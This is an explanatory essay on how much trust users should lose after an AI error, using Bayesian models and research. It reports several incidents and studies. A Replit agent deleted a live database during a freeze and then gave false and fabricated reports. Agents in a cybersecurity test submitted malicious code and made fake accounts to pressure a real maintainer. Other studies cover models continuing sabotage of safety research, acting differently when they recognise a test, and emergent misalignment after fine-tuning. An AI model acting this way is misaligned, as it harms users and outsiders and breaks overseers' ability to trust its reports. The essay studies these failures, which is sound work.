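In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan, P. Kevin Castel, sanctioned two lawyers who had filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, calls the fake citation the best-known of AI's legal mistakes. The error is vivid because the invented cases come with names, courts and dates. It is also highly diagnostic for a user who doesn't know how the tool works.

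Suppose a lawyer believes that a research tool looks up its citations in a database, but gives a 5 per cent chance that it writes them from memory. A tool that looks cases up might accidentally cite a non-existent one, say, once in 100,000 citations, while one that writes from memory might do so once in 20. An invented case therefore has a likelihood ratio of 5,000 in favour of writing from memory.

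Even after the lawyer has checked 100 citations and found them all genuine, one invented case raises the probability that the tool writes from memory to 61 per cent. The rate of invented citations the lawyer should expect rises from about 1 in 39,000 to about 1 in 33. A wrong date in a real case would have had a much smaller effect, because both kinds of tool get dates wrong.

A lawyer who already knows how such tools work learns little from the same error. Someone 95 per cent sure that the tool writes from memory expects 4.75 per cent of its citations to be invented, and 5 per cent after seeing an invented one. In 2023 many users may have learned how the tools worked from the lawyers' error. After thousands of similar cases, users at the end of 2026 have less to learn from the next one, though citing a fabricated case is just as embarrassing.

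Fake citations are also unusually easy to catch, because anyone can search for the case and find that it doesn't exist. Hicks notes that AI's legal mistakes also include arguments that quietly hurt the client. The lawyer, the opponent and the court might all miss such an error, and it would then never enter the record from which the lawyer judges the tool.

### An agent that deletes data and misreports it

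In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze meant to prevent changes. It then falsely told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin had complained before the deletion that the tool was hiding faults in his program by producing fake data and fake reports.

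The deletion may not be the most diagnostic part of this story, though it is the most vivid. Replit had not separated the development database from the one customers used, so an ordinary mistake by the agent could reach live data. Even a fairly careful agent would make such a mistake sooner or later. The deletion is evidence of carelessness only to the extent that a careless agent would do it more often, and the ignored freeze suggests that this agent was not very careful.

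The false reports damage the evidence for the agent's earlier successes, which a deletion alone can't do. Lemkin had begun by praising the tool for testing its own work, so part of his good experience with it consisted of the tool's own reports. If a faulty agent reports success whatever happens, it is about as likely as a sound agent to report success. An unchecked report of success therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and shouldn't have counted towards the clean record.

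In the firm's two-type mixture, suppose the agent has reported 50 successful tasks and then makes an error. If the user checked all 50, the chance that the agent is faulty is 0.02 per cent after the error, and its expected error rate is 0.10 per cent. If the user checked only ten and now learns that the agent's reports are worthless, those figures are 53 per cent and 10.7 per cent. In the second case, most of the fall in trust comes from discarding the 40 unchecked successes.

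The agent may have made its false statement about restoring the data out of ignorance. Fortune reports that Lemkin thought it had either fabricated its answer or not known about the available recovery options. An agent that didn't know the options would make the same statement without having a general tendency to misreport, and honest but poorly informed agents may be quite common. The fake reports about Lemkin's own program are harder to explain by ignorance, so they are stronger evidence of such a tendency.

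Other agents have destroyed data and then described the loss accurately. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), describes how Claude Opus 5 destroyed a working database it had mistaken for a test one, and reported the mistake as its own. Backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that erased the syllabus and a year of lecture notes, then admitted to carelessness.

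In both cases the user lost a great deal, and the deletion is evidence about how the agent handles files, but the user's record of earlier tasks is still as reliable as it was. A confession made after the user has found the damage has a likelihood ratio near 1, because even an agent that hides its failures has nothing left to hide by then. The professor's agent replied that the professor was right to be angry, so the loss was presumably already known, and the Replit agent confessed when Lemkin questioned it. An accurate report made before anyone has noticed the loss is much better evidence of honest reporting.

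### Errors that reach the news

Lemkin saw the deletion himself, but most people who know of it read about it. That changes what they can infer from it, because news reports are not a random sample of all the uses of a system.

Suppose people give an agent 10 million tasks a month. A careful agent wrongly deletes something once in a million tasks, and a careless one does so once in 100,000. One in ten of these deletions becomes a story that everybody hears, so a careful agent produces one story a month on average and a careless one produces ten. A reader who initially thinks the agent is equally likely to be careful or careless hears a story this month.

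If the deletion had happened to the reader's own files, the likelihood ratio would be 10, and the probability that the agent is careless would rise to 91 per cent. But the reader knows only that at least one story appeared. The chance of that in a month is 63 per cent if the agent is careful and practically 100 per cent if it is careless, so the ratio is 1.6 and the probability rises to 61 per cent. A reader who followed the news closely enough to know that there was only one story would have strong evidence that the agent is careful, since a careless agent would have produced about ten. Exactly one story is about 800 times as likely from a careful agent as from a careless one.

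How much a reader can learn from a story also depends on how many people use the product. At 100,000 tasks a month, even a careless agent would produce a story only about once in ten months, so hearing one has a likelihood ratio of 9.6, almost as high as seeing the deletion first-hand. At 100 million tasks a month, both kinds of agent make the news every month, and a story has a ratio of 1. An early scandal about a new product therefore deserves more attention than the same scandal two years later, when millions more people are using it.

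All of this assumes that the reader knows how many tasks there were and what share of failures become stories, which usually nobody does. For invented citations, the numerator of the failure rate is fairly well known. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) describes Damien Charlotin's database of legal decisions in cases where generative AI produced fake citations or other false content. Hicks puts its total at more than 2,000 decisions worldwide, and *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 cases in the UK, some of them only suspected.

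The 2,000 decisions prove that the failure happens repeatedly, but a lawyer can't work out how often to expect it without knowing how many documents were filed with the help of AI. Hicks cites surveys in which most legal professionals used general-purpose AI tools at work, as did 96 per cent of one group of law students and graduates in summer jobs at firms. If lawyers and people representing themselves filed 2 million documents with the help of AI, 2,000 decisions would mean one detected fabrication in 1,000 documents. With 20 million documents, it would be one in 10,000. Neither rate would include the fabrications that no court noticed.

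The size of a reported failure can mislead, as can its frequency. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Inferences from alarming events*, consider an extreme event, such as a nuclear accident or a cluster of bad reactions to a drug, that first draws attention to a problem. People notice such an event only if it exceeds some threshold size. It is tempting to treat the event's actual size as that threshold, forgetting that people would have noticed a smaller event too. Pratt and Zeckhauser find that this mistake can easily overstate risk by a factor of 3.

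Suppose that, after a year of widespread use, the first newsworthy failure of an AI agent costs a company $1 million. Journalists would also have reported a $200,000 failure, so failures of $200,000 or more happen about once a year. If harm follows a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1, only one in five of those reaches $1 million, so failures that large happen about once in five years. Concluding that they happen once a year would overstate their frequency fivefold.

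The mistake typically overstates the frequency by a factor of about 3, whatever the distribution of sizes. The factor is 1/U, where U is the share of newsworthy failures that are at least as large as the one that occurred. That failure was itself a random draw from the newsworthy ones, so U is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, provided that sizes vary continuously. The factor therefore exceeds 2 in half of cases and 3 in a third of them, and its geometric mean is e, or about 2.7.

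Hydrologists face the same problem when a flood prompts them to review flood defences. Barlow, Sherlock and Tawn (2019), in *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules*, study the river Lune in northern England, which in December 2015 reached the highest peak flow ever recorded on a British river. Using data up to 2014, the standard method estimated that a flood that large would occur less than once in 1,000 years. Adding 2015 changed the estimate to about once in 200 years. Barlow and colleagues show that planners who ignored the fact that the flood had prompted the analysis would build far more protection than they needed. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) makes the same point about the rainfall that preceded the Vargas disaster, where the last observation was the largest on record.

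Barlow and colleagues suspect that leaving the flood out errs in the other direction, because the largest values carry the most information about the tail. They also note that estimates for the Lune jumped after a flood in 1995 and then stayed at about the new level for years, so the jump may have corrected an earlier underestimate. They recommend methods that keep the event but allow for the fact that it triggered the analysis.

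A user who starts to think about an assistant's reliability only when it fails can overestimate its error rate. Suppose the true rate is 1 per cent, and each of many users waits for the first error and divides one by the number of answers so far. Their estimates will average 4.7 per cent, because some of them meet an error very early. Under Bayes' rule, a learner who has seen 99 correct answers and then one mistake should hold the same belief whether they had planned to stop at 100 answers or at the first error. But the learner has to remember all the correct answers, and someone who began paying attention at the error may not.

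### Faults in one task and faults in the whole system

A user who sees a diagnostic error can infer that something is wrong, but may not know how much of the system is affected. Suppose a firm uses its assistant to review contracts and to draft emails. A local fault, such as an outdated file of contract law, damages only one kind of work, while a system-wide fault, such as a badly configured server, damages both. Each kind of work again has a 5 per cent chance of a fault, with an error rate of 20 per cent if there is one and 0.1 per cent if there isn't.

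If the assistant's first contract review is wrong, the firm should raise its expected error rate for contracts from 1.1 to 18.3 per cent, as before. The error rate it should expect for emails depends on the share of contract faults that are system-wide. The table assumes that local faults in the two kinds of work arise independently.

| Share of faults that are system-wide | Chance of a fault in emails after the contract error | Expected error rate for emails |
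|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 13% | 2.7% |
| 1 in 5 | 22% | 4.4% |
| 1 in 2 | 47% | 9.5% |
| All | 91% | 18.3% |

Someone who stops using the assistant entirely after one bad contract is implicitly assuming the bottom row, while someone who keeps using it for emails without concern is assuming the top one. Either could be right, depending on what causes faults in systems of this kind. The next section covers how far faults in real AI systems spread from one task to another.

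If the assistant already has a good record on one task, an error on the other should reduce trust in the first much less. In the middle row, one fault in five is system-wide. Suppose the firm has had 20 good emails before it tries its first contract. If that contract review is wrong, the expected error rate for contracts rises from 0.9 to 17.9 per cent, but the rate for emails rises only from 0.11 to 0.16 per cent. A system-wide fault would very probably have caused errors in the emails already, so the contract error is evidence almost entirely of a local fault. The firm should stop relying on the assistant for contracts but can go on using it for emails much as before, provided that the system has not changed since those 20 emails. Later experiments with easy and hard tasks give some indication of whether users separate tasks in this way.

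Evidence about the cause of an error can change the expected error rate for emails a lot while barely changing the rate for contracts. Suppose the firm has no record on emails, and on the day of the contract error a colleague in another department complains of strange results from the same assistant. If that complaint is ten times more likely under a system-wide fault than otherwise, the expected error rate for emails rises from 4.4 to 14.1 per cent. Suppose instead that the firm finds the contract file is two years out of date. If that discovery is ten times more likely under a local fault in contracts than otherwise, the rate for emails falls from 4.4 to 1.4 per cent. In both cases the rate for contracts ends up between 19 and 20 per cent.

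The kind of error is evidence about its cause. An invented court case suggests that the tool generates specific details from memory, so distrust should extend to other details it supplies from memory, such as dates, quotations and page numbers, even in work unrelated to law. Distrust should extend much less to the tool's summary of a judgment the lawyer has pasted in, even though that is also legal work, because the tool has the text to work from.

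The same model applies to other people's failures, with another firm's copy replacing the contracts and one's own copy replacing the emails. In the original example, the supplier made its setup mistakes separately at each firm, so a neighbour's faulty copy gave no reason to suspect one's own. If all the firms send their requests to a single hosted model, a fault in it is system-wide and affects every firm, so a neighbour's failure on a similar task is nearly as informative as one's own.

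Replit's failure had at least two causes, and each affects a different range of work. Because the platform did not separate development data from live data, every customer with a similar project was exposed, whatever the project was for. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was introducing automatic separation, better recovery of deleted data and a mode in which the agent can plan without touching anything. Those changes are good reason to worry less about another deletion, but they do nothing about false reports, which affect any task where the user takes the agent's word for the result. Lemkin went back to using the tool the day after he discovered the deletion. He told Fortune that if he had known what he had since learned about AI tools, he would have challenged the agent's account of the deletion instead of relying on it.

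## Whether AI systems have hidden failure modes

A hidden fault can justify a sharp loss of trust only if errors cluster, so that one bad answer makes others more likely. If an assistant's errors fall at random among its answers, the small drop in trust from the independent-trial model is correct, however suspicious the user is.

One measure of clustering is the error rate just after an error divided by the error rate just after a correct answer. This ratio is 1 for a system that fails independently at a single fixed rate. Among the 1,000 copies in the earlier example, those that get their first answer wrong get 18.3 per cent of their second answers wrong, while the others get 0.9 per cent wrong, so the ratio is about 20.

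Researchers seldom report this ratio, but readers can often calculate it from their counts. Its meaning depends on what the two answers have in common. They may be two tries at the same question, two turns of a conversation, two tasks for the same version of a model, or any two answers from a model with a general fault. A high ratio for repeated tries at one question is no reason to distrust the answers to other questions.

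### The same question asked again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer and then a bad one. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave two small open models 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a test of whether models give unsafe answers. Each model answered each prompt five times, and an automated grader marked every answer safe or unsafe.

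| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that were unsafe | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one unsafe answer | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts expected if all had the same failure rate | about 1,840 | about 177 |
| Chance that another try is unsafe, given one unsafe answer | at least 45% | at least 29% |

The last two rows follow from the first two. Qwen gave about 2,135 unsafe answers to only 771 prompts, an average of 2.8 in five tries at each. For an unsafe answer picked at random, we should therefore expect at least 45 per cent of the other tries at the same prompt to be unsafe too. Qwen was at least ten times more likely to give an unsafe answer after an unsafe answer to the same prompt than after a safe one, and Gemma was more than sixty times more likely.

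The grader may have inflated these ratios. It agreed with a human on 80 per cent of 200 answers, and if it misgraded the answers to a given prompt in the same way every time, failures would look more clustered than they are.

Some errors disappeared on resampling. In a separate run of 150 tries per prompt, 7 of Qwen's 771 failing prompts and 8 of Gemma's 84 never produced an unsafe answer, so about one in ten of Gemma's failing prompts looks like a fluke. The longer run also produced at least one unsafe answer on 790 of the 4,923 prompts that Qwen had answered safely five times out of five, and on 214 of Gemma's 5,610.

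A failure on one prompt also predicts failures on similar prompts, but much more weakly. Broadwater and Broadwater ranked the prompts with five safe answers by how closely they resembled prompts that had failed. Later failures were 2.4 times as common in the top tenth as among all such prompts for Qwen, and 1.7 times as common for Gemma. A user who gets a bad answer therefore has strong reason to doubt the model on that question and some reason to doubt it on similar ones, but learns little about unrelated ones.

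Larger models also have failures confined to one kind of task. *FailureScope* (2026) tested five models on 363 long conversations, several times each. In one group of ten tasks, the model had to follow changing instructions and refer back to much earlier material. The GPT and Claude models failed about nine of the ten, while DeepSeek-v3.2 passed all of them. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the failure recurs, so it is a real mode, and it is local, like the firm's outdated file of contract law. In another group, of 21 tasks, only GPT-5.4 failed, and the paper suggests that the testing software was at fault rather than the model.

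### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

If failure rates differ this much between prompts, a short test will probably miss the worst ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to estimate how bad those would be. They call the chance that a query produces an unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Researchers can measure this even for a query that has never produced the behaviour, by sampling its answers many times or, for a specific answer, by reading the probability directly from the model.

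The method uses only the upper tail of these probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that this tail should often follow a simple law, in which the negative logarithm of the largest elicitation probability among n queries falls by about the same proportion each time n grows tenfold.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability is 1 in 1,000, and the tenth-highest, which is about the maximum expected from 100 queries, is 1 in 10,000. The negative natural logarithm of the maximum therefore falls from 9.21 at 100 queries to 6.91 at 1,000, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 5.18 at 10,000 queries and 3.89 at 100,000.

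| Number of queries | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |

No query in the test produced the behaviour more than once in 1,000 tries, but one query in 100,000 can be expected to produce it about once in 50 tries. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values instead of two, which makes the estimate less sensitive to chance, though they warn that it still depends on which queries happen to be in the test.

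The method was tested on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models, each before and after assistant training. When it forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86 per cent of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, 72 per cent did. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the tail. A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the test assumes that later queries come from the same source as the early ones.

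*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) later made similar forecasts for 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases each. It used a random 30 per cent of these prompts to forecast the worst case among the other 70 per cent, and found the forecasts reliable at several levels of harm. This was an easier test, because the forecasts covered little more than twice as many prompts as they were based on, and a random split can put paraphrases of one request in both sets. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes models so that the method of Jones and colleagues forecasts their tail risk accurately, which suggests that the forecasts are not already accurate for every model.

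These forecasts weaken the case for a sharp loss of trust in one respect. A developer who expected about one failure in 100,000 queries learns almost nothing new about the model from seeing one, like the lawyer who already knew that the research tool wrote from memory. A user without the forecast learns more, but mostly about the kind of query that failed.

### Errors within a conversation

A model's earlier answers stay in the text it works from, so a mistake early in a conversation can affect later answers. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) tested five models, most released in 2025, on 238 real exchanges between patients and doctors on Reddit. Each model answered the patient's questions in order, with its previous answers in view, and another model graded its answers against the doctor's. Depending on the model, a wrong answer was between 1.9 and 6.1 times as likely if the previous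 answer was wrong.

These ratios are well below the firm's 20, partly because errors were common. Even the best model, GPT-5, gave fully correct answers only 41.2 per cent of the time. The ratio cannot reach 20 if a model gets more than one in 20 answers wrong after a correct one.

The ratio doesn't show that the first error caused the second. Some patients have harder problems, and a model may get several of their questions wrong for unrelated reasons. In either case, the user should expect the next answer in the conversation to be worse. But starting a new conversation removes the cause only if the model is building on its own mistake.

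A conversation with one wrong answer can still contain correct ones. In nearly a third of its conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave at least one fully correct answer and at least one completely wrong one.

Some kinds of misconduct depend much more heavily on what has already happened. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. It reports that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 ever began sabotage unprompted. But Mythos Preview sometimes continued sabotage that was already under way, about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 did. A single act of sabotage would therefore be strong evidence about the rest of the session, even for a model that almost never starts it. The institute adds that the models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

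### Replaying one incident

After a serious failure, an investigator can put the system back in the same situation many times to find out whether the failure was a fluke or a failure mode. Suppose the investigator considers the two equally likely, and expects a fluke to recur in 1 in 1,000 replays and a failure mode to recur in 60 per cent of them. A recurrence on the first replay would raise the probability of a failure mode to 99.8 per cent, while three replays without one would lower it to 6 per cent. Learning as much from the system's ordinary record can take hundreds of answers, because the system is seldom in the situation that matters.

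In July 2026 UK AISI found that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 such runs out of 122 across several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes 9 of them to its own model, Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs. That leaves one in the 79 runs of other models. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that nobody was harmed.

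*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the full study, replayed that case. During long tasks, the software around the model periodically replaces the earlier work with a summary. The researchers had Mythos 5 continue from the summary made just before the malicious submission, while another program, with no internet access, imitated the replies of the outside world. They also added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

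Mythos 5 continued the attack in every observed replay, even with all 16 additions, so the behavior was not a fluke of wording or sampling. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 replays. When asked directly in the same situations, it often answered that the attack would harm a real person.

A replay that starts just before the act shows what the model does in that situation, but not how often it gets there. The original runs are better evidence of how often it does, and Mythos 5 took no unsanctioned action in 34 of 43. To learn how far the behaviour extends, Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 new simulated scenarios and counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

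| Model | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The failures cluster strongly by version. Someone using one of these eight models without knowing which, with each equally likely, should expect an attempt 14 per cent of the time in a scenario like this. After seeing one, they should expect another 44 per cent of the time, about five times as often as after a run without one. If they know the model was Mythos 5, the incident gives them little reason to distrust Mythos 5.1, whose rate was 200 times lower.

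That last inference is weaker than it appears from the numbers, because newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility in 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret for a related reason: in 89 per cent of its runs, its written reasoning described the results it was getting as fabricated. Every scenario was a cybersecurity challenge, so the rates cannot be used to estimate how often the same models misbehave when they draft emails.

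A hidden state may also lie outside the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. The search found four cases, involving more than one version of Claude. All four came from tests built by one outside partner, in which a configuration error had connected the model to the open internet although its instructions described a simulation without internet access. Most of the transcripts came from settings where nothing similar could have happened, so four in 481 million is not a failure rate. But the pattern shows that any further incident was likely to be in that partner's other tests, whichever Claude model was taking them.

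### Emergent misalignment

Each fault described so far is limited to a particular question, conversation, version or setup. One bad answer justifies distrust of everything a model does only if different kinds of bad behaviour share a cause. The best evidence that they can share one comes from experiments with *fine-tuning*, in which researchers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

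In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect they named *emergent misalignment*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice in the same subjects did not have this effect.

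It also appeared when the researchers trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model receives only a score for each answer. Rewarding wrong answers in one subject was enough to produce it. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Edward Turner and colleagues in which a fairly small model gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while remaining almost perfectly coherent.

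In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) measured the effect in four models. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and GPT-4o graded the answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 |
| Qwen3 | 93 | 82 | 61 |
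| Qwen3.5 | 89 | 84 | 54 |

The GPT models' figures are clearer evidence. Both Qwen models became much less coherent even after training on secure code, so some of their low scores may reflect incoherent rather than malicious answers.

How strongly a bad answer points to this fault depends on how much more often faulty assistants give it than ordinary ones do. Suppose one assistant in 1,000 has the fault. A faulty assistant gives malicious replies to 40 per cent of innocent questions like the one about money, while an ordinary assistant does so once in 100,000. The faulty assistant also writes insecure code in 80 per cent of programming tasks, against 20 per cent for an ordinary one. One malicious reply then raises the probability of the fault from 0.1 to 98 per cent, while one piece of insecure code raises it only to 0.4 per cent, even though training on insecure code produced the fault.

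### The persona inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the shared cause inside GPT-4o. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which correspond to something a person can recognise. They compared 2.1 million features before and after the bad fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then strengthened or weakened these features to see which ones changed the model's behaviour.

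The feature with the strongest effect, called the "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Its activity distinguished every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Several other influential features relate to sarcasm.

Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from the text it first trains on. A careless or malicious character would give the bad advice in the fine-tuning examples, so training on them strengthens that character along with its other habits. This is close to the firm's mixture, with the character as the hidden state and the bad advice as one of its symptoms.

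In 2026 Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah at Anthropic generalised this account into the persona selection model, in which training chooses and refines one of the many characters that an AI model can play. Costa and Vicente argue that bad fine-tuning also damages the mechanism that keeps these characters distinct. They had each model play 100 different people and, in each role, answer every question in a moral values questionnaire ten times. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings, 0 or 5, in 73 per cent of its answers, up from 19 per cent. Repeated answers to the same question in the same role also became less consistent.

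The fine-tuned models still rated care and fairness highly, whereas the original models rated both low when they played a toxic person. This suggests that a bad character had not simply taken over. In Qwen3, internal activity also varied along fewer independent directions across roles after the bad training, though the difference was small except in the last layers.

The loss of consistency is the weakest part of the case. Costa and Vicente's measure of consistency fell by an average of 75 per cent after training on insecure code, but also by 60 per cent after training on secure code, so fine-tuning of any kind caused most of the loss. The shift to extreme ratings is better evidence, although secure code also produced a milder shift, with GPT-4o at 48 per cent. Costa and Vicente accept that selection and damage can occur together.

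I think the disagreement matters to a user mainly because it affects what they can learn by asking again. A model with a stable bad character should give the same sort of bad answer next time, so a good second answer would be reassuring, whereas a model with damaged machinery may answer the same question well once and badly the next time. GPT-4o was given 3,000 combinations of role and question and answered each ten times. Its answers to the same combination differed by at least four points on the six-point scale in 109 cases after training on insecure code, in 2 after training on secure code and in none before training. With a fault like that, a good second answer doesn't show that the model is sound.

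### From induced faults to released models

In most of these experiments, researchers created the fault on purpose, so the results show that a single cause can produce many kinds of bad behaviour, but not how often released models contain such a cause. Wang and colleagues suggest three ways the fault could arise in practice. Developers may train on data that contains more mistakes than they realise, someone may plant bad examples, or a model may learn to exploit weaknesses in how its training is scored (*reward hacking*). Costa and Vicente cite work that produced emergent misalignment through reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, which is closer to how companies train the models they sell.

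Other results suggest that the full effect is uncommon. Bad examples had to make up about a quarter of the training data for health advice, and three quarters for code, before the misalignment showed in tests. A model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks scored zero on Wang and colleagues' main test of misalignment, although it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Training on ordinary text written by people caused broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to start with. The effect is also easy to reverse. In one case, training on about 120 examples of secure code removed it almost completely.

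Given these results, a general fault of this kind is a poor first explanation for an ordinary mistake by a widely used model. It is more plausible for an assistant that a firm has fine-tuned on its own records, especially if nobody checked them for errors. Fine-tuning on good data could also damage the assistant, since the Qwen models became less coherent after training on secure code.

A clean test result does not rule the fault out. When only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already much more active, but the model scored zero for misalignment on all 44 test questions. A developer can look for such a feature inside its own model, but a user sees only the answers.

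## From lower trust to stopping, testing and returning

A user who sees only the answers still has to decide what to do after an error. Their decision is a poor guide to how much trust they have lost, because they choose between distinct options, such as checking an answer or sending it as it is, or keeping a subscription or cancelling it. If they were already close to preferring the other option, a small loss of trust is enough to make them switch.

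### The cutoff for relying on an answer

Suppose a wrong answer costs the firm $200 if it reaches a customer, and customers always complain about wrong answers. An employee can check an answer for $3 and corrects nine errors in ten. A clerk can write the answer without the assistant for $5 but gets one in 200 wrong, so the average cost is $6. If the firm expects the assistant to make errors at a rate e, an answer from the assistant costs 200e on average without a check and 3 + 20e with one.

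| Expected error rate | Send unchecked | Check first | Use the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99% | $1.98 | $3.20 | $6.00 |
| 1.96% | $3.92 | $3.39 | $6.00 |
| 10.7% | $21.42 | $5.14 | $6.00 |
| 18.3% | $36.55 | $6.65 | $6.00 |

Setting the costs equal gives two cutoffs. The firm should send answers unchecked while it expects an error rate below 1.67 per cent, check them between 1.67 and 15 per cent, and use the clerk above 15 per cent.

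The first two rows describe the learner with the uniform prior, before and after the boiling-point error that followed 99 correct answers. Trust falls by one percentage point, yet the firm should go from checking nothing to checking everything. If a check cost $4 instead of $3, the lower cutoff would be 2.2 per cent and the firm should still check nothing after the error.

The quality of the alternative matters just as much. Suppose a rival assistant costs the same and gets 1.5 per cent of its answers wrong. The one-point fall is then a good reason to cancel the first assistant. The cancellation is evidence only that the user now expects the first assistant's error rate to be above 1.5 per cent, not that the user thinks it is useless.

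Close to a cutoff, the wrong choice also costs little. At 1.96 per cent, sending answers unchecked costs the firm 53 cents more per answer than checking them.

Conversely, a large change in belief may not change behaviour. Biswas and colleagues list this among the ways users can fail to adjust to an AI's accuracy, since the belief they report changes but their reliance doesn't. It isn't always a failure. A firm that should already check every answer when it expects 5 per cent to be wrong should still check every answer when it expects 10 per cent to be wrong.

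### The value of carrying on

These cutoffs treat each answer as a separate decision. But a user who keeps using the machine also learns whether it is any good, and can stop later if it isn't. Keller and Rady calculate the value of being able to learn and then stop.

The user in their model can switch at any time from a risky machine, whose failure rate is unknown, to a safe one with a known running cost. The risky machine costs less than the safe one if its failure rate is low and more if it is high. The best policy is to use the risky machine until the probability that its failure rate is high passes a cutoff, then switch.

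If a good machine never breaks down, the cutoff for a single user is

p* = (r + λ)s / ((rh + s)λ)

where λ is the bad machine's breakdown rate, h the average cost of a breakdown, s the safe machine's cost per period, and r the rate at which the user discounts future costs. Keller and Rady's illustrations use λ = 1, h = 8, s = 2 and r = 1. A user who ignored the future would switch when the expected cost of breakdowns, 8p, exceeded 2, which is at a probability of 25 per cent. The formula gives 40 per cent.

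The gap comes from the option to quit. At 40 per cent, committing to the risky machine forever would cost 3.2 per period. Being able to switch after the first breakdown saves 1.2, which brings the cost down to 2, the same as the safe machine's. Two users who act together should keep using the risky machines until 50 per cent, because each also learns from the other's machine.

A single breakdown need not end the trial if good machines sometimes break down too. Suppose a good machine in the same example breaks down once every 20 periods on average. The cutoff then has no simple formula, but Keller and Rady prove a lower limit for it, which is 34 per cent here. A user who gave a 2 per cent chance that the machine was bad would raise it to 29 per cent after a breakdown. That is below the limit, so the user should keep going.

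Airbus returned to nickel-cadmium batteries for its A350 after lithium-ion batteries caught fire on Boeing's 787. It could learn from Boeing's fires because, as in Keller and Rady's model, the two companies were trying the same technology. Switching could be right even if Airbus thought lithium-ion batteries were probably safe. Suppose it had put the chance that they failed too often at 10 per cent, and thought a fire five times as likely if they did. One fire would raise that chance to 36 per cent. Leaving aside what Airbus might learn by carrying on, it should then switch if the loss from a bad battery would be more than 1.8 times the gain from a good one. The gain from lithium-ion was lower weight, which is small compared with the harm from a fire in an aircraft.

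### What a user who stops can't learn

In Keller and Rady's model, a single user whose belief passes the cutoff switches to the safe machine and never goes back. The safe machine yields no evidence about the risky one, so the belief that caused the switch doesn't change, even if it is wrong.

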